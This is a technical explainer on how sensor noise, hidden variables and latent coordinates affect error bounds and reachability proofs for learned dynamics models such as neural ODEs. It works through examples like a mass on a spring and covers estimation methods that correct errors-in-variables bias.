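# Measurement noise, hidden variables and latent states in error bounds for learned dynamics models

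## What a learned dynamics model is compared with

A dynamics model is a mathematical rule that predicts how a physical system will move from its present condition. Engineers have traditionally derived such rules from physics. When the physics is too complicated or partly unknown, as when a robot pushes an object across a table, they now often use a neural network trained on recordings of the motion instead. Planning software runs this learned dynamics model forward to check whether an intended manoeuvre ends in a collision. Verification software can also prove that no motion the model predicts from a given range of starting conditions enters a forbidden region.

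A proof about a learned dynamics model applies to the machine only if we also know an error bound, a limit on how far the model and the machine can differ. This bound has to come from sensors, which are noisy and rarely measure everything that matters.

### The system, its sensors and the learned equation

The physical state of a system, written x, is the list of variables that, together with the inputs, determine its future motion. A mass on a spring has two, its position and its velocity. If u stands for the inputs that a controller chooses, the state obeys a differential equation:

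dx/dt = f(x, u) + w

The function f, called the vector field, gives the rate of change at every state, and for a real machine nobody knows it exactly. The term w is the process disturbance, an unknown input such as a gust of wind that changes the state itself. What the sensors deliver is the measurement:

y = h(x) + η

Here h selects or combines state variables and η is measurement noise. A sensor error changes only the recorded value, not the motion of the mass, unless a controller reacts to the reading. A gust that shifts the mass by a millimetre changes all its later motion, but in the log the shift can look the same as a millimetre of sensor error.

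A neural ordinary differential equation, or neural ODE, is a differential equation whose right-hand side is a neural network g:

dx̂/dt = g(x̂, u)

The hat distinguishes the model's state from the machine's. Training adjusts the weights of g until the solutions of this equation resemble the recorded motion.

### What a reachability tool proves

The reachable set of the model at time t contains every state that the model can be in at that time, given a set X₀ of possible starting states and a set U of allowed inputs:

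R(t) = { x̂(t) : x̂(0) ∈ X₀, and u(s) ∈ U for all s up to t }

No computer can follow infinitely many trajectories one by one, and the exact set rarely has a simple shape. Tools therefore compute a larger set R̄(t) that is easier to describe. The computed set is sound if it leaves nothing out:

R(t) ⊆ R̄(t)

Because R̄(t) is sound, every trajectory of the model avoids the unsafe states whenever R̄(t) does. The model may or may not reach them if R̄(t) touches them, since R̄(t) may include states that no trajectory visits. Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Analysis of a General Class of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, describe their tool NNVODE as sound and incomplete for this reason.

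*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) presents DiffReach, a tool that computes such a set. It encloses the solutions in a polynomial plus an interval that covers the polynomial's error, called the remainder. The tool divides time into short steps. Within each step, it builds the polynomial by repeatedly substituting the current approximation into the integral form of the equation. It then picks a trial interval for the remainder and substitutes once more. If the new remainder falls inside the trial interval, the enclosure is valid and the tool tightens it; otherwise, the tool widens the interval and tries again. A separate method, CROWN, supplies lower and upper linear bounds on the output of the neural network in the equation. The enclosure at the end of one step is the starting set for the next.

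This calculation does not involve the machine itself. In a cruise-control study, for example, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues verified a neural network that controls the distance between a car and the car ahead, using three different models of the cars. One was the benchmark's original hand-written model. The other two were neural ODEs, one linear and one nonlinear, trained on simulation data. In both, the links between position, velocity and acceleration were fixed in advance, and the network supplied only the rate at which acceleration changes. All three computed sets stayed clear of the unsafe distances. The original model gave the smallest set and the linear neural ODE the largest. The computations took 14.9 seconds for the original model, 0.86 seconds for the linear neural ODE and 998.7 seconds for the nonlinear one. The agreement between the three proofs is some reassurance, but none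 of them gives a number for the difference between any two of the models, and none involves a real car.

Shen and Chou write, "Guarantees are with respect to the learned dynamics." They add that users can enlarge the sets by calibrated bounds on the model's error. Their calculation starts from a box around the estimated state, because sensing errors, modelling errors or disturbances may have made the true state differ from the estimate. This box accounts for error in the initial state, but not for error in the learned vector field, which continues to act at every later instant.

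Mismatches of this kind occur even between two pieces of software. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) gives safety proofs for a neural car controller on a straight highway, but reports a significant gap between the verified model and the simulator that came with the case study. Despite the proof, the controller can behave unsafely where the simulator departs from the model's assumptions. A mismatch can also cause false alarms. In *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression*, Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson (2026) search a learned model for inputs that lead to a violation, then replay each candidate on the original system. Some candidates cause no violation there, and the researchers use those to refine the model.

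### Model error and measured residual

The claim a user wants is "the model error is at most δ on this region". With D for the region of states and inputs, it reads:

‖f(x, u) − g(x, u)‖ ≤ δ for every (x, u) in D

Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues (2025) show in *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* why this inequality is the right one to aim for. If it holds, every true trajectory inside D also solves the learned equation with an extra unknown term of size at most δ. A reachability tool can treat that term as another disturbance, alongside w. The sound set it computes then contains the real system's motion for as long as that motion stays in D.

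Their method for proving the inequality divides the region into boxes. In each box, it replaces f with a linear approximation that has a guaranteed error bound, and a network verifier searches for a point where the gap could exceed the tolerance. If no such point exists, the method certifies the box. If the verifier finds a point that is only an artefact of the approximation, the method splits the box and repeats the check. The method requires either f itself or linear functions known to bound it from above and below, and neither is available for a machine known only through its sensors.

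The claim must also hold at every point in the region, so a low average error is no substitute for δ. One network that Mathiesen and colleagues tested, which predicts fifty steps of a simple quadratic system, had a mean squared error of only 0.002 on validation data. The verifier certified 99.03% of the region but still returned 29 counterexamples with errors above the tolerance of 0.1. In another test, they checked a small network against a larger one that had learned the Lorenz system, a standard chaotic system, from observed trajectories. A bound obtained this way limits the difference between the two networks but doesn't show how far the larger one is from the Lorenz system.

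According to *Reduced-Order Models* (2026), there is currently no accepted way to certify in advance that a particular prediction from a neural dynamics model is valid. Classical linear reduced-order models (compressed versions of physics simulations) came with such certificates as standard. In practice, people use data instead, but they can only compute a different quantity from it. Suppose the sensors measure every state variable, so that y = x + η, and readings arrive every Δ seconds.

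| | Model error | Measured residual |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | e(x, u) = f(x, u) − g(x, u) | rₖ = (yₖ₊₁ − yₖ)/Δ − g(yₖ, uₖ) |
| Evaluated at | the true physical state | the sensor reading |
| Contains | only the gap between f and g | that gap, plus noise, disturbance and the effect of the finite time step |

Substituting y = x + η into the second formula gives the exact relation between the two:

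rₖ = e(xₖ, uₖ) + (ηₖ₊₁ − ηₖ)/Δ − [g(xₖ + ηₖ, uₖ) − g(xₖ, uₖ)] + ρₖ

The last term, ρₖ = (xₖ₊₁ − xₖ)/Δ − f(xₖ, uₖ), combines the disturbance during the step with the difference between the average rate of change over the step and the instantaneous rate at its start.

A learned model's residuals can include sensor noise as well as model error, which is easy to overlook. In *Safety Verification of Model Based Reinforcement Learning Controllers*, Gupta and Hwang (2020) split their recorded transitions into training and validation sets, and compare the predicted and observed changes of state on the validation set. From these differences they construct upper and lower confidence limits for each state variable. They add the resulting set to the learned dynamics and call a controller safe if the enlarged reachable tube misses the unsafe states. The reliability of the tube therefore depends on the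 limits. If the recorded states are noisy, the limits reflect both model error and sensor noise, and the procedure does not separate the two.

### A mass on a spring behind a position sensor

A 1 kg mass on a frictionless spring of stiffness 4 N/m has position q and velocity v, which obey dq/dt = v and dv/dt = −4q. Suppose a learned model has the first equation right but gives dv/dt = −3.9q for the second. The model error is then (0, −0.1q), and on the region |q| ≤ 1 m, |v| ≤ 2 m/s it is at most δ = 0.1 m/s². Calculating δ this way requires the true equations, but the user has only the model and a sensor that measures position to within 1 mm.

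Giving the user a velocity sensor as well, accurate to within 1 mm/s and read every 0.01 seconds, isolates the effect of noise. If two successive velocity readings are off by 1 mm/s in opposite directions, they add 0.002/0.01 = 0.2 m/s² to the residual. The finite step adds up to 0.04, and the position noise about 0.004. A perfect model could therefore have a residual of about 0.24 m/s², while the model above could have none at q = 1 m, where its error is largest. Longer steps shrink the noise term but enlarge the finite-step term, and for this simple difference quotient the worst-case sum never drops below about 0.18 m/s², nearly twice the error the user is trying to detect. Smoothing over many readings reduces the effect of random noise, but noise in the network's training inputs also biases the fitted model.

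Without the velocity sensor, the residual can no longer be computed directly from the readings, because g needs a velocity. At q = 0, the position reading is the same whether the mass is moving at 2 m/s in one direction or the other. A network that receives only this reading must predict the same rate of change in both cases, so it is wrong by at least 2 m/s in one of them, however much data it was trained on. Differences between successive positions give the velocity, but only to within about 0.22 m/s at this sampling rate, roughly two hundred times the velocity sensor's error. Whether a history of readings determines the missing variables at all is a question of observability, which Islam and Bhadani (2026) study for a neural ODE of an electrical circuit in *Control-Theoretic View of Neural ODEs*.

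Finally, suppose a camera replaces the position sensor. An encoder, a network that compresses a short run of images into two numbers z = (z₁, z₂), provides the input to a learned model dz/dt = G(z). These latent coordinates need not be a position and a velocity, and they have no units. Dividing both by 1000 and rescaling the networks to match would reduce an error of 0.01 in dz/dt to 0.00001 without changing any prediction about the mass. A bound in latent coordinates therefore has physical meaning only if some relation between z and x is guaranteed. *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space* (2025) requires the latent model to remain a sound abstraction of the original system. Models with internal coordinates of this kind are already common in verification. For example, the damped-oscillator benchmark of Manzanas Lopez and colleagues includes neural ODEs that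 run on three or four coordinates, with an output layer that converts the result back to two.

### From data points to regions and trajectories

Even perfect measurements give the model error only at the recorded points. Extending a bound to other points requires a regularity assumption, such as a limit on how quickly the error can change from one state to the next. In *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020) use a Lipschitz constant L as this limit. If every point of the region is within b of a data point, and the error at the data points is at most e₀, then the error anywhere in the region is at most Lb + e₀. In their one-dimensional illustration, this is 0.1919 × 0.3633 + 0.1161, or about 0.186, so more than a third of the bound comes from the Lb term, which covers points without data. They estimate L from the steepest slopes between pairs of samples, assuming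 that the true dynamics are deterministic. Noise can easily produce two samples with the same input and different outputs, which makes the slope between them infinite.

A bound on the vector field limits how fast the model and the system drift apart, so a user must propagate it through time to bound the distance between their trajectories. The two springs above oscillate at 2 and about 1.975 radians per second. If they are released together from q = 1 m, they are in opposite phase and almost 2 m apart after roughly two minutes, although the model error never exceeds 0.1 m/s². Knuth and colleagues found the same effect in a two-dimensional simulated system, where their bound on the error of a single time step was 0.215. When they executed plans without feedback, the largest deviation from the plan averaged 12.84 over 70 random pairs of start and goal. A feedback law that steered back towards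 the plan at every step kept the worst deviation to 0.199. In the uncorrected run that they plot, the system had drifted out of the region where the bound applied.

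## How sensor noise biases the fitted model and its residuals

Sensor noise distorts the residuals used to check a learned dynamics model, as the example of the mass on the spring showed. It also distorts the training data, and the resulting error is harder to notice because a model fitted to noisy readings can be systematically wrong and still have smaller residuals than the true equation.

### Noise in the inputs of a regression

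Training a model on recorded motion is a regression problem on pairs of inputs and targets. The usual method, least squares, picks the function that minimizes the average squared distance between its predictions and the targets. If only the targets are noisy and their errors have zero mean, the errors cancel as the pairs accumulate, and the fit converges to the true relation. This property is called consistency. Noise in the inputs does not cancel, as *Characterizing Measurement Error in the German Socio-Economic Panel* (2025) explains in its review of the linear case. Some of the largest input readings are large only because of noise, so their targets are smaller than the inputs suggest, and the fitted line is too flat. A regression with noise in both the inputs and the targets is called an errors-in-variables problem.

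This problem arises whenever a noisy sensor records a dynamical system. To fit a model that predicts one step ahead, a user takes the reading yₖ as the input and the next reading yₖ₊₁ as the target. Every reading except the first and last therefore appears once as a target and once as an input, with the same error both times.

The simplest system that shows the effect has one state variable and no process disturbance:

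xₖ₊₁ = a xₖ,  yₖ = xₖ + ηₖ

Suppose the states average zero, and the noise has zero mean and is independent of the state and from one reading to the next. Substituting the readings for the states gives

yₖ₊₁ = a yₖ + (ηₖ₊₁ − a ηₖ)

The bracket is the error term of the regression. It contains ηₖ, and so does the input yₖ. *Measurement Errors as Bad Leverage Points* (2018) traces the bias to this correlation between input and error. Its size follows from the formula for the least-squares slope:

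â = Σ yₖ yₖ₊₁ / Σ yₖ²

As the number of pairs grows, the average of yₖ yₖ₊₁ tends to a·var(x), because the two noise terms are independent and their product averages zero. In the average of yₖ², however, each error multiplies itself, so the limit is var(x) + var(η). Therefore

â → a · var(x) / (var(x) + var(η))

Any amount of noise makes the fraction less than one, an effect called attenuation bias. Zhang and Yi (2020), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Error-Contaminated Time Series Data under Autoregressive Models*, prove the corresponding result for a single long record of a system driven by a random disturbance. They also find attenuation when the noise multiplies the state instead of adding to it.

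### A wrong model with smaller residuals

Take a = 0.9, var(x) = 1 and a noise variance of 0.1, with data that consist of many one-step pairs from different starting states. The fitted slope tends to 0.9/1.1, or 0.818. For any candidate slope b, the mean squared residual is

E[(yₖ₊₁ − b yₖ)²] = (a − b)² var(x) + (1 + b²) var(η)

| Model | Slope | Part due to model error | Part due to noise | Mean squared residual |
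|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.900 | 0 | 0.181 | 0.181 |
| Fitted | 0.818 | 0.007 | 0.167 | 0.174 |

The wrong model fits the noisy data better than the true model because its smaller slope passes on less of the noise in the input. This lowers the residual by 0.014, and the model error adds back only 0.007. The wrong model still fits better if a process disturbance of variance 0.19 keeps the variance of x at 1, as in Zhang and Yi's setting. Both residuals then rise by 0.19, to 0.371 for the true model and 0.364 for the wrong one.

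More data does not remove the bias, because the limit of â does not depend on the number of pairs. A longer record only brings the estimate closer to 0.818. Held-out data from the same sensor does not reveal the bias either. The expected residuals are again 0.181 for the true model and 0.174 for the fitted one, so a user who selects models by validation error will pick the wrong model.

The slope 0.818 is the best linear rule for predicting the next reading from the current one, so it is the right choice for forecasting the sensor's output. A reachability proof, however, depends on the map from the true state to the next true state, whose slope is 0.9. Starting at a true state of 1, the system is at 0.349 after ten steps, while the fitted model predicts 0.134. A reachable set computed with the fitted model therefore shrinks too fast and leaves out states that the system visits. Attenuation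 can also make an unstable system look stable. With the same variances, a system with a = 1.05 grows without limit, but its fitted slope is 0.955, so the fitted model decays to zero.

A user who knows the noise variance can subtract it from the denominator. *Estimation in a simple linear regression model with measurement error* (2018) describes this correction with an estimate of the noise variance in place of the exact value. In the example, subtracting the true variance of 0.1 gives a slope of 0.9/(1.1 − 0.1) = 0.9. An error in the variance makes the corrected slope wrong. Using 0.2 instead gives a slope of 0.9/(1.1 − 0.2) = 1, so the fitted model never decays.

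### Several variables and neural networks

When the model has several state variables, noise in one input also shifts the coefficients of correlated inputs, so the bias may not pull every coefficient towards zero. Nonlinear terms add an offset. For example, the square of a noisy reading x + η averages x² + var(η) instead of x².

Patel, Manickam and colleagues (2022), in *Error-in-variables modelling for operator learning*, extended the attenuation formula to many dimensions. Operator learning fits a network that maps one whole function to another, for example the present temperature profile of a rod to its rate of change. With û and v̂ for the noise-free input and output, as long vectors of numbers, and noise of variance σ² on each entry of the input, the best linear fit is

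L = E[v̂ ûᵀ] (E[û ûᵀ] + σ² I)⁻¹

If the true operator is linear, this formula gives a separate attenuation factor, λ/(λ + σ²), for each principal direction of the input data, where λ is the data's mean square along that direction. With σ² = 0.1, the factor is 0.91 where λ = 1 and 0.09 where λ = 0.01. The fit is therefore worst for motions that the training data barely contain, which may be the ones that matter in an emergency.

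Their main experiment trained a network to learn a nonlinear operator from the Burgers equation, a standard test problem in fluid dynamics. The operator maps a function u to the spatial derivative of u², and the training examples had white noise in both the inputs and the outputs. Over 1000 test inputs of unit size, the learned operator's output had an average size of 2.40, against 7.75 for the true operator. The largest outputs were 4.42 and 12.45, respectively. Weight decay and dropout, two common precautions against overfitting, did not remove the shortfall, which suggests that the noisy input caused it, not an excess of free parameters.

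As a remedy, Patel and colleagues put a low-pass filter in front of the network and fitted the filter's cutoff together with the network's weights. The filter helps if the true signal is smooth and the noise is not. On the Burgers problems, it recovered the operator at noise levels where ordinary least squares failed. On the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a chaotic system, the two methods did about equally well, so the size of the bias depends heavily on what the network has to learn.

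### Rates of change from noisy readings

To train a neural ODE on rates of change, a user has to estimate them from the readings, most simply with the difference quotient of the previous section, over a time step Δ. Suppose each reading is within ε of the truth and the second derivative of the signal is at most M in size. The two reading errors add up to at most 2ε, and division by Δ turns this into 2ε/Δ. By Taylor's theorem, the average slope over the step differs from the slope at its start by at most ΔM/2. Together:

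error ≤ 2ε/Δ + ΔM/2

For ε = 0.001 and M = 1, the bound depends on the step as follows:

| Step Δ | Noise term | Curvature term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2.000 | 0.0005 | 2.001 |
| 0.01 | 0.200 | 0.005 | 0.205 |
| 0.063 | 0.032 | 0.032 | 0.063 |
| 0.5 | 0.004 | 0.250 | 0.254 |

The total is smallest when the two terms are equal, at Δ = 2√(ε/M), where it is 2√(εM). For the spring in the previous section, with a velocity sensor accurate to 1 mm/s and M = 8 m/s³, this gives the floor of 0.18 m/s² mentioned there. Because of the square root, a sensor four times as accurate only halves the error. Sampling faster makes a plain difference between neighbouring readings less accurate.

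Averaging over many readings does better if the errors are random. Brunel (2008), in *Parameter estimation of ODE's via nonparametric estimators*, analyses a method that first fits a smooth curve through the readings and differentiates it, then picks the parameters for which the model's vector field best matches the curve's slope along its length. Brunel proves the method is consistent if the curve and its slope both converge to the truth, the vector field is Lipschitz in the state, and no other parameter values give the same rates of change along the observed trajectory.

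The smoothed states still contain some noise, so the errors-in-variables problem shrinks but does not vanish. Lian (2009), in *Time-varying Coefficients Estimation in Differential Equation Models with Noisy Time-varying Covariates*, calculated what remains for a linear equation with coefficients that change over time. With n readings and a smoothing window of width s, the bias is of order

s² + 1/(n s²)

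The s² term comes from smoothing, which flattens real bends in the trajectory. The other term arises because the smoothed state and slope are computed from the same readings and share their noise. A window width proportional to n^(−1/4) balances the two terms, and the bias then falls in proportion to 1/√n.

### Fitting whole trajectories

Another way to avoid this bias is to fit the model without using the readings as inputs. The user guesses a starting state and parameters, solves the differential equation, and compares the solution with every reading. An optimiser then adjusts the starting state and parameters together to minimise the squared differences. At every instant the model's input is its own computed state, which contains no sensor noise, so only the targets are noisy.

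Much training code starts each segment of the recording at a raw reading instead of treating the starting state as an unknown, and part of the bias then returns. In the scalar example, starting at a noisy reading and fitting only the reading ten steps later gives a slope of 0.9/1.1^(1/10), or 0.891. That is much closer to 0.9 than the one-step value of 0.818, but still too small.

Brunel notes that fits of this kind are statistically efficient in theory but often troublesome in practice. Every trial set of parameters requires solving the differential equation again, and the optimiser can stop at a local optimum far from the best fit. The method also assumes that the equation can reproduce the whole recording, with no process disturbance pushing the system off its predicted path, and the usual version assumes independent measurement errors. *Autocorrelated measurement processes and inference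 for ordinary differential equation models* (2022) considers sensors whose errors persist from one reading to the next, for instance because the instrument reports values on a coarse grid. If the correlation between successive errors is 0.5 and halves with each further reading, the average of a long record has three times the variance it would have with independent errors, so a user who assumes independence will understate the variance by that factor.

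Chaotic systems are the hardest case because nearby trajectories separate exponentially, on a timescale called the Lyapunov time. Even a tiny numerical error in the solver eventually makes the computed trajectory diverge from the data. Fung (2025), in *Overcoming error-in-variable problem in data-driven model discovery by orthogonal distance regression*, shows this for the Lorenz system. Although the form of the equations was known and only the parameters were free, the best fit Fung found diverged from the data after about seven time units.

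### Orthogonal distance regression

Fung's solution is to allow for small errors in both the readings and the equation. In a plot of target against input, ordinary least squares measures only the vertical distance from each point to the line, while orthogonal distance regression measures the shortest distance and so allows for error in the input too. For the scalar system, the squared shortest distance is the squared residual divided by 1 + b². Its average is 0.181/1.81 = 0.100 for the true slope and 0.174/1.669 = 0.104 for the attenuated one, so the true slope fits better.

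This requires knowing the relative size of the errors in the inputs and targets. If the system also has the process disturbance of variance 0.19, the targets contain more error than the inputs, and minimizing the unweighted perpendicular distance gives a slope of 1, which is too high. Dividing the squared residual by 0.29 + 0.1b² instead, where 0.29 is the combined variance of the noise and disturbance in the target, recovers the true slope of 0.9.

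For a differential equation, Fung treats the true state at every sampling time as an unknown, alongside the coefficients of the equation. The method minimises a sum of three penalties:

- the squared distance between each reading and the estimated true state, divided by twice the variance of the sensor noise,
- the squared mismatch between the rate of change of the estimated states and the rate that the equation predicts, divided by twice the variance allowed for such mismatches,
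- a weak penalty on large coefficients.

The second penalty keeps the method usable on long chaotic recordings. Several earlier methods required the estimated states to satisfy the equation exactly, but Fung allows a small mismatch at each step, so numerical errors no longer accumulate.

He built this into ODR-BINDy, a version of SINDy. SINDy writes each rate of change as a sum of a few terms chosen from a library such as x, y and xy, and its standard form assumes that all the noise is in the rates of change and none is in the states. ODR-BINDy starts with the full library, tries removing each term in turn, and refits the states and coefficients each time. It then drops the term whose removal leaves the model with the highest Bayesian evidence. This score rewards good fit and penalises needless terms.

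Fung tested ODR-BINDy on simulated data from the Lorenz, Rössler and Van der Pol systems, and counted a run as successful if it recovered exactly the right terms. Fung ran ODR-BINDy and two of the three main competing methods 64 times at each setting, with fresh noise each time, and ran the third, modified-SINDy, 20 times. ODR-BINDy reliably recovered the Lorenz equations with noise of up to 30% of the signal's standard deviation, and did better than the competing methods on all three systems. With 1000 readings and 20% noise, it took less than 90 seconds on a laptop, while two other methods that also estimate the true states took more than 130 and more than 300 seconds.

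These results should be discounted somewhat. Fung gave the method the true noise level and did not search exhaustively for the best settings for the competing methods, although he did give one of them ten times as many readings. The method failed on a damped oscillator with 10% noise. The numerical error shrank as the motion died down, but the allowed mismatch stayed constant, so the method returned an equation with too few terms. It found the correct equation when he supplied the actual decay of the numerical error, which a user would not normally know.

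### Weak-form regression

Weak-form methods avoid differentiating the data. Lyons, Dukic and Bortz (2026), in *From Individual Trajectories to Population Densities*, use one called WENDy to find growth laws for individual cells from microscope recordings. WENDy starts with a test function φ(t), a smooth bump that is zero outside a short time window. Multiplying the equation dx/dt = g(x) by φ and integrating by parts gives

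−∫ x(t) φ′(t) dt = ∫ g(x(t)) φ(t) dt

The derivative now acts on φ, whose formula is known exactly. Weighted sums of the readings approximate both integrals. Each bump gives one equation, and a series of bumps along the recording gives a regression problem, b = Gw, for the unknown coefficients w. Because the sums average over many readings, halving the interval between readings halves the noise variance of the left-hand side. It would quadruple the noise variance of a derivative estimated from the difference between neighbouring readings.

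The readings still appear on both sides, in b and in G, so this is again an errors-in-variables problem. Ordinary least squares also treats the errors of the different equations as independent and equally large. *Weak-Form Inference for Hybrid Dynamical Systems in Ecology* (2024) calls this assumption fundamentally incorrect, since the weak form correlates the errors in time and G usually depends nonlinearly on the data. WENDy therefore proceeds in rounds:

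1. Solve the problem by ordinary least squares for a first estimate of w.
2. Calculate how a small error in each reading would change each equation's residual at that w. With these sensitivities in a matrix J and the noise covariance Σ, the residuals have covariance JΣJᵀ, to first order.
3. Solve again, giving less weight to equations with large errors and allowing for the correlations.
4. Repeat with the new w until it stops changing.

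This form of WENDy requires equations of known form that are linear in the unknown coefficients, which rules out a neural network with free weights. According to *Weak Form Scientific Machine Learning* (2025), a later version based on maximum likelihood drops the linearity requirement and accepts any noise distribution the user specifies. Wider bumps suppress more noise, but Fung points out that the weak form acts as a low-pass filter and can remove fast motion along with the noise unless the sampling is much faster than the signal.

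### Instrumental variables

The bias in the scalar example comes from an error that the input and the residual share. An instrumental variable is a third quantity that is correlated with the input but not with the error term. The previous reading, yₖ₋₁, will do. Put it in place of one factor yₖ in both sums of the least-squares formula:

â = Σ yₖ₋₁ yₖ₊₁ / Σ yₖ₋₁ yₖ

Each product now uses two different readings, so the noise variance no longer appears in the averages. With the mean square of xₖ₋₁ equal to 1, the numerator averages a² = 0.81 and the denominator a = 0.9, and their ratio is the true slope. The user doesn't need to know the noise variance, but the noise does have to be independent from one reading to the next. xₖ also has to depend on xₖ₋₁, because if it hardly does, the denominator is close to zero and the estimate varies widely.

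Ruzayqat, Bortz and Dukić (2026), in *WAIVES*, apply this idea to systems with a random process disturbance, where the weak form can give biased estimates even with a perfect sensor. The disturbance within a time window changes the states in that window, so the regression's input and error term depend on the same random pushes. In the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, random pushes drive a variable away from its mean while a restoring pull draws it back. For this process, they prove that the weak-form least-squares estimate of the pull converges to zero, so a longer record does not correct the bias.

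WAIVES divides the recording into pairs of neighbouring, non-overlapping windows. The later window supplies the regression equation and the earlier one supplies the instrument. Future random pushes are independent of past ones, so the instrument is uncorrelated with the error, and it remains correlated with the input as long as both windows lie within the system's memory. A short gap between the windows protects against sensor noise that persists over a few readings. The method also estimates the noise variance R by extrapolating the mean squared change between readings to zero time separation, where real motion contributes nothing and only 2R remains. It then replaces y² with y² − R and y³ with y³ − 3Ry to remove the offset in nonlinear terms.

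The tests covered nine simulated systems, with 1000 separate recordings of each and noise between 0.1% and 30% of the signal's standard deviation. Each recording gave one estimate. Some of the results were:

| System | Parameter | True value | Mean estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ornstein–Uhlenbeck | rate of return to the mean | 1.5 | 1.497 | 0.126 |
| Double well, with two stable states | linear coefficient | 1 | 1.003 | 0.149 |
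| Lorenz system with random forcing | b | 28 | 28.027 | 0.355 |
| Lorenz-96, 120 variables | constant forcing | 8 | 7.99 | 0.04 |
| Cox–Ingersoll–Ross, with state-dependent disturbance | coefficient of the state | −2 | −2.10 | 0.75 |

### Why consistency is not an error bound

The means in this table, taken over a thousand recordings, are close to the true values, as they should be after a bias correction. But a user has only one recording, and a single estimate can easily be far off. For the Cox–Ingersoll–Ross system, the standard deviation of 0.75 is more than a third of the true coefficient. Even for the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, with 200,000 readings in each recording, about one estimate in twenty would miss the true rate by more than 0.25 if the errors are roughly normal.

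Ruzayqat and colleagues supply confidence intervals, and on the four systems for which they report coverage, the intervals contained the true values about as often as they should. A 95% interval still misses the true value in about one recording in twenty. The theory behind the intervals holds in the limit as the number of windows grows and the time between samples shrinks. The intervals are also for the coefficients of an equation whose form the user already knows, whereas the bound δ that a reachability proof needs has to cover every state in the region, including places where the learned function has the wrong shape.

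No refinement of these estimators can rule out a slope a with certainty if the noise is normally distributed. Such noise has no largest value, so any slope could produce the readings in a finite record, though most would be extremely unlikely to. Certainty requires a hard limit on the error of each reading, such as the position sensor's 1 mm limit.

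## Guaranteed error bounds from states measured with bounded noise

A hard limit on sensor error rules out some explanations of a recording, so a user can reason about all that remain, including the worst one.

Assume that the sensors measure every state variable and that each reading is within ε of the true state:

yₖ = xₖ + ηₖ,  ‖ηₖ‖ ≤ ε

For simplicity, we work in discrete steps, so f(x, u) now denotes the state one sampling interval after x, and g(x, u) denotes the model's prediction of that state. For a neural ODE, we compute g by solving the learned equation over one interval. We first assume there is no process disturbance, so xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ).

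### From the residual to the model error

The measured residual is now rₖ = yₖ₊₁ − g(yₖ, uₖ). Substituting the readings for the states gives

f(xₖ, uₖ) − g(xₖ, uₖ) = rₖ − ηₖ₊₁ + [g(yₖ, uₖ) − g(xₖ, uₖ)]

The error ηₖ₊₁ has size at most ε. The bracket is the change in the model's prediction when its input moves from the true state to the reading. If L is the learned model's Lipschitz constant, the most its output can change per unit change of state, the bracket is at most Lε. Therefore

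‖f(xₖ, uₖ) − g(xₖ, uₖ)‖ ≤ ‖rₖ‖ + (1 + L)ε

A process disturbance of size at most w̄ adds w̄ to the right-hand side of the inequality. The inequality holds regardless of how the user trained g, so it also applies when g has attenuation bias.

The bound is (1 + L)ε even if every residual is zero. Over a short interval the state hardly moves, so L is close to 1 and this floor is about 2ε. Dividing it by the interval Δ to get a rate of change gives 2ε/Δ, the same noise term as for the difference quotient.

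The same rearrangement shows that the model error is at least ‖rₖ‖ − (1 + L)ε, so a residual larger than (1 + L)ε proves that the model is wrong. Noise can also hide model error, so subtracting (1 + L)ε from the residual does not give an upper bound. Suppose the true system is xₖ₊₁ = 0.9xₖ, the model predicts 0.9x + 0.15, and ε = 0.1. The model is wrong by 0.15 everywhere, but if the first reading is 0.056 too low and the second 0.1 too high, the residual is about zero. Subtracting the noise would then suggest a perfect model. The correct upper bound is 0.19, which covers the true error of 0.15.

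The inequality holds at the true state xₖ, which the user knows only to within ε. A similar calculation bounds the error at the reading yₖ by ‖rₖ‖ + (1 + L_f)ε, where L_f is the Lipschitz constant of the true system. The user can compute L from the network's weights but has to assume a value for L_f.

### Isolated pairs and long records

No method can improve on this floor in general if the data consist of isolated pairs, each with a starting reading and the next one. Take the model g(x) = 0.9x and a pair that it fits exactly, so that the second reading is 0.9 times the first. Two quite different systems could have produced it:

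- The system is xₖ₊₁ = 0.9xₖ, and both readings are exact.
- The system is xₖ₊₁ = 0.9xₖ + 1.9ε, the first reading is ε too high and the second is ε too low.

The model error is zero in one case and 1.9ε in the other. A bound valid for both systems must therefore be at least 1.9ε, which equals (1 + L)ε. More such pairs from separate experiments, however many, do not lower this minimum if they all have zero residual, because the same two measurement errors could have occurred in each pair.

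In a single long recording, however, every reading except the first and last belongs to two pairs and has the same error in both. A reading that is ε too low at the end of one step cannot be ε too high at the start of the next. Suppose the model fits a whole recording exactly, while the real system is xₖ₊₁ = 0.9xₖ + c for some constant offset c. Subtracting one equation from the other shows how the sensor errors must have developed:

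ηₖ₊₁ = 0.9ηₖ − c

Whatever the first error was, this sequence tends to −10c. The offset moves the system's resting point by 10c, and the sensor would have to be wrong by that amount for ever. Since no error exceeds ε, the offset can be at most 0.1ε. For a record of n steps, the largest offset that can stay hidden is 0.1ε(1 + 0.9ⁿ)/(1 − 0.9ⁿ):

| Steps in the record | Largest hidden offset |
|---|---|
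| 1 | 1.90ε |
| 5 | 0.39ε |
| 10 | 0.21ε |
| 20 | 0.13ε |
| 50 | 0.10ε |

This nineteenfold improvement assumes that there is no process disturbance and that the model error is the same at every state. A constant disturbance of size w̄ can cancel an offset of the same size, which raises the limit to 0.1ε + w̄. Without the second assumption, the improvement can disappear. Suppose the real system is xₖ₊₁ = −xₖ and its state alternates between ε and −ε. If the sensor's error is always the negative of the state, every measurement is zero, and so is every prediction of the model 0.9x. Every residual is then zero, yet the model error is 1.9ε at every state visited. A long record therefore improves on the residual inequality only if the user restricts the form that f can take.

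### The consistent set

The usual restriction is that the system is linear, xₖ₊₁ = A xₖ + B uₖ, with unknown matrices A and B. The consistent set then contains every pair (A, B) for which some errors of size at most ε satisfy

yₖ₊₁ − ηₖ₊₁ = A(yₖ − ηₖ) + B uₖ for every k

If the assumptions hold, the true system is in this set, so the largest distance between the learned model and any system in it, over the region of interest, is a guaranteed error bound.

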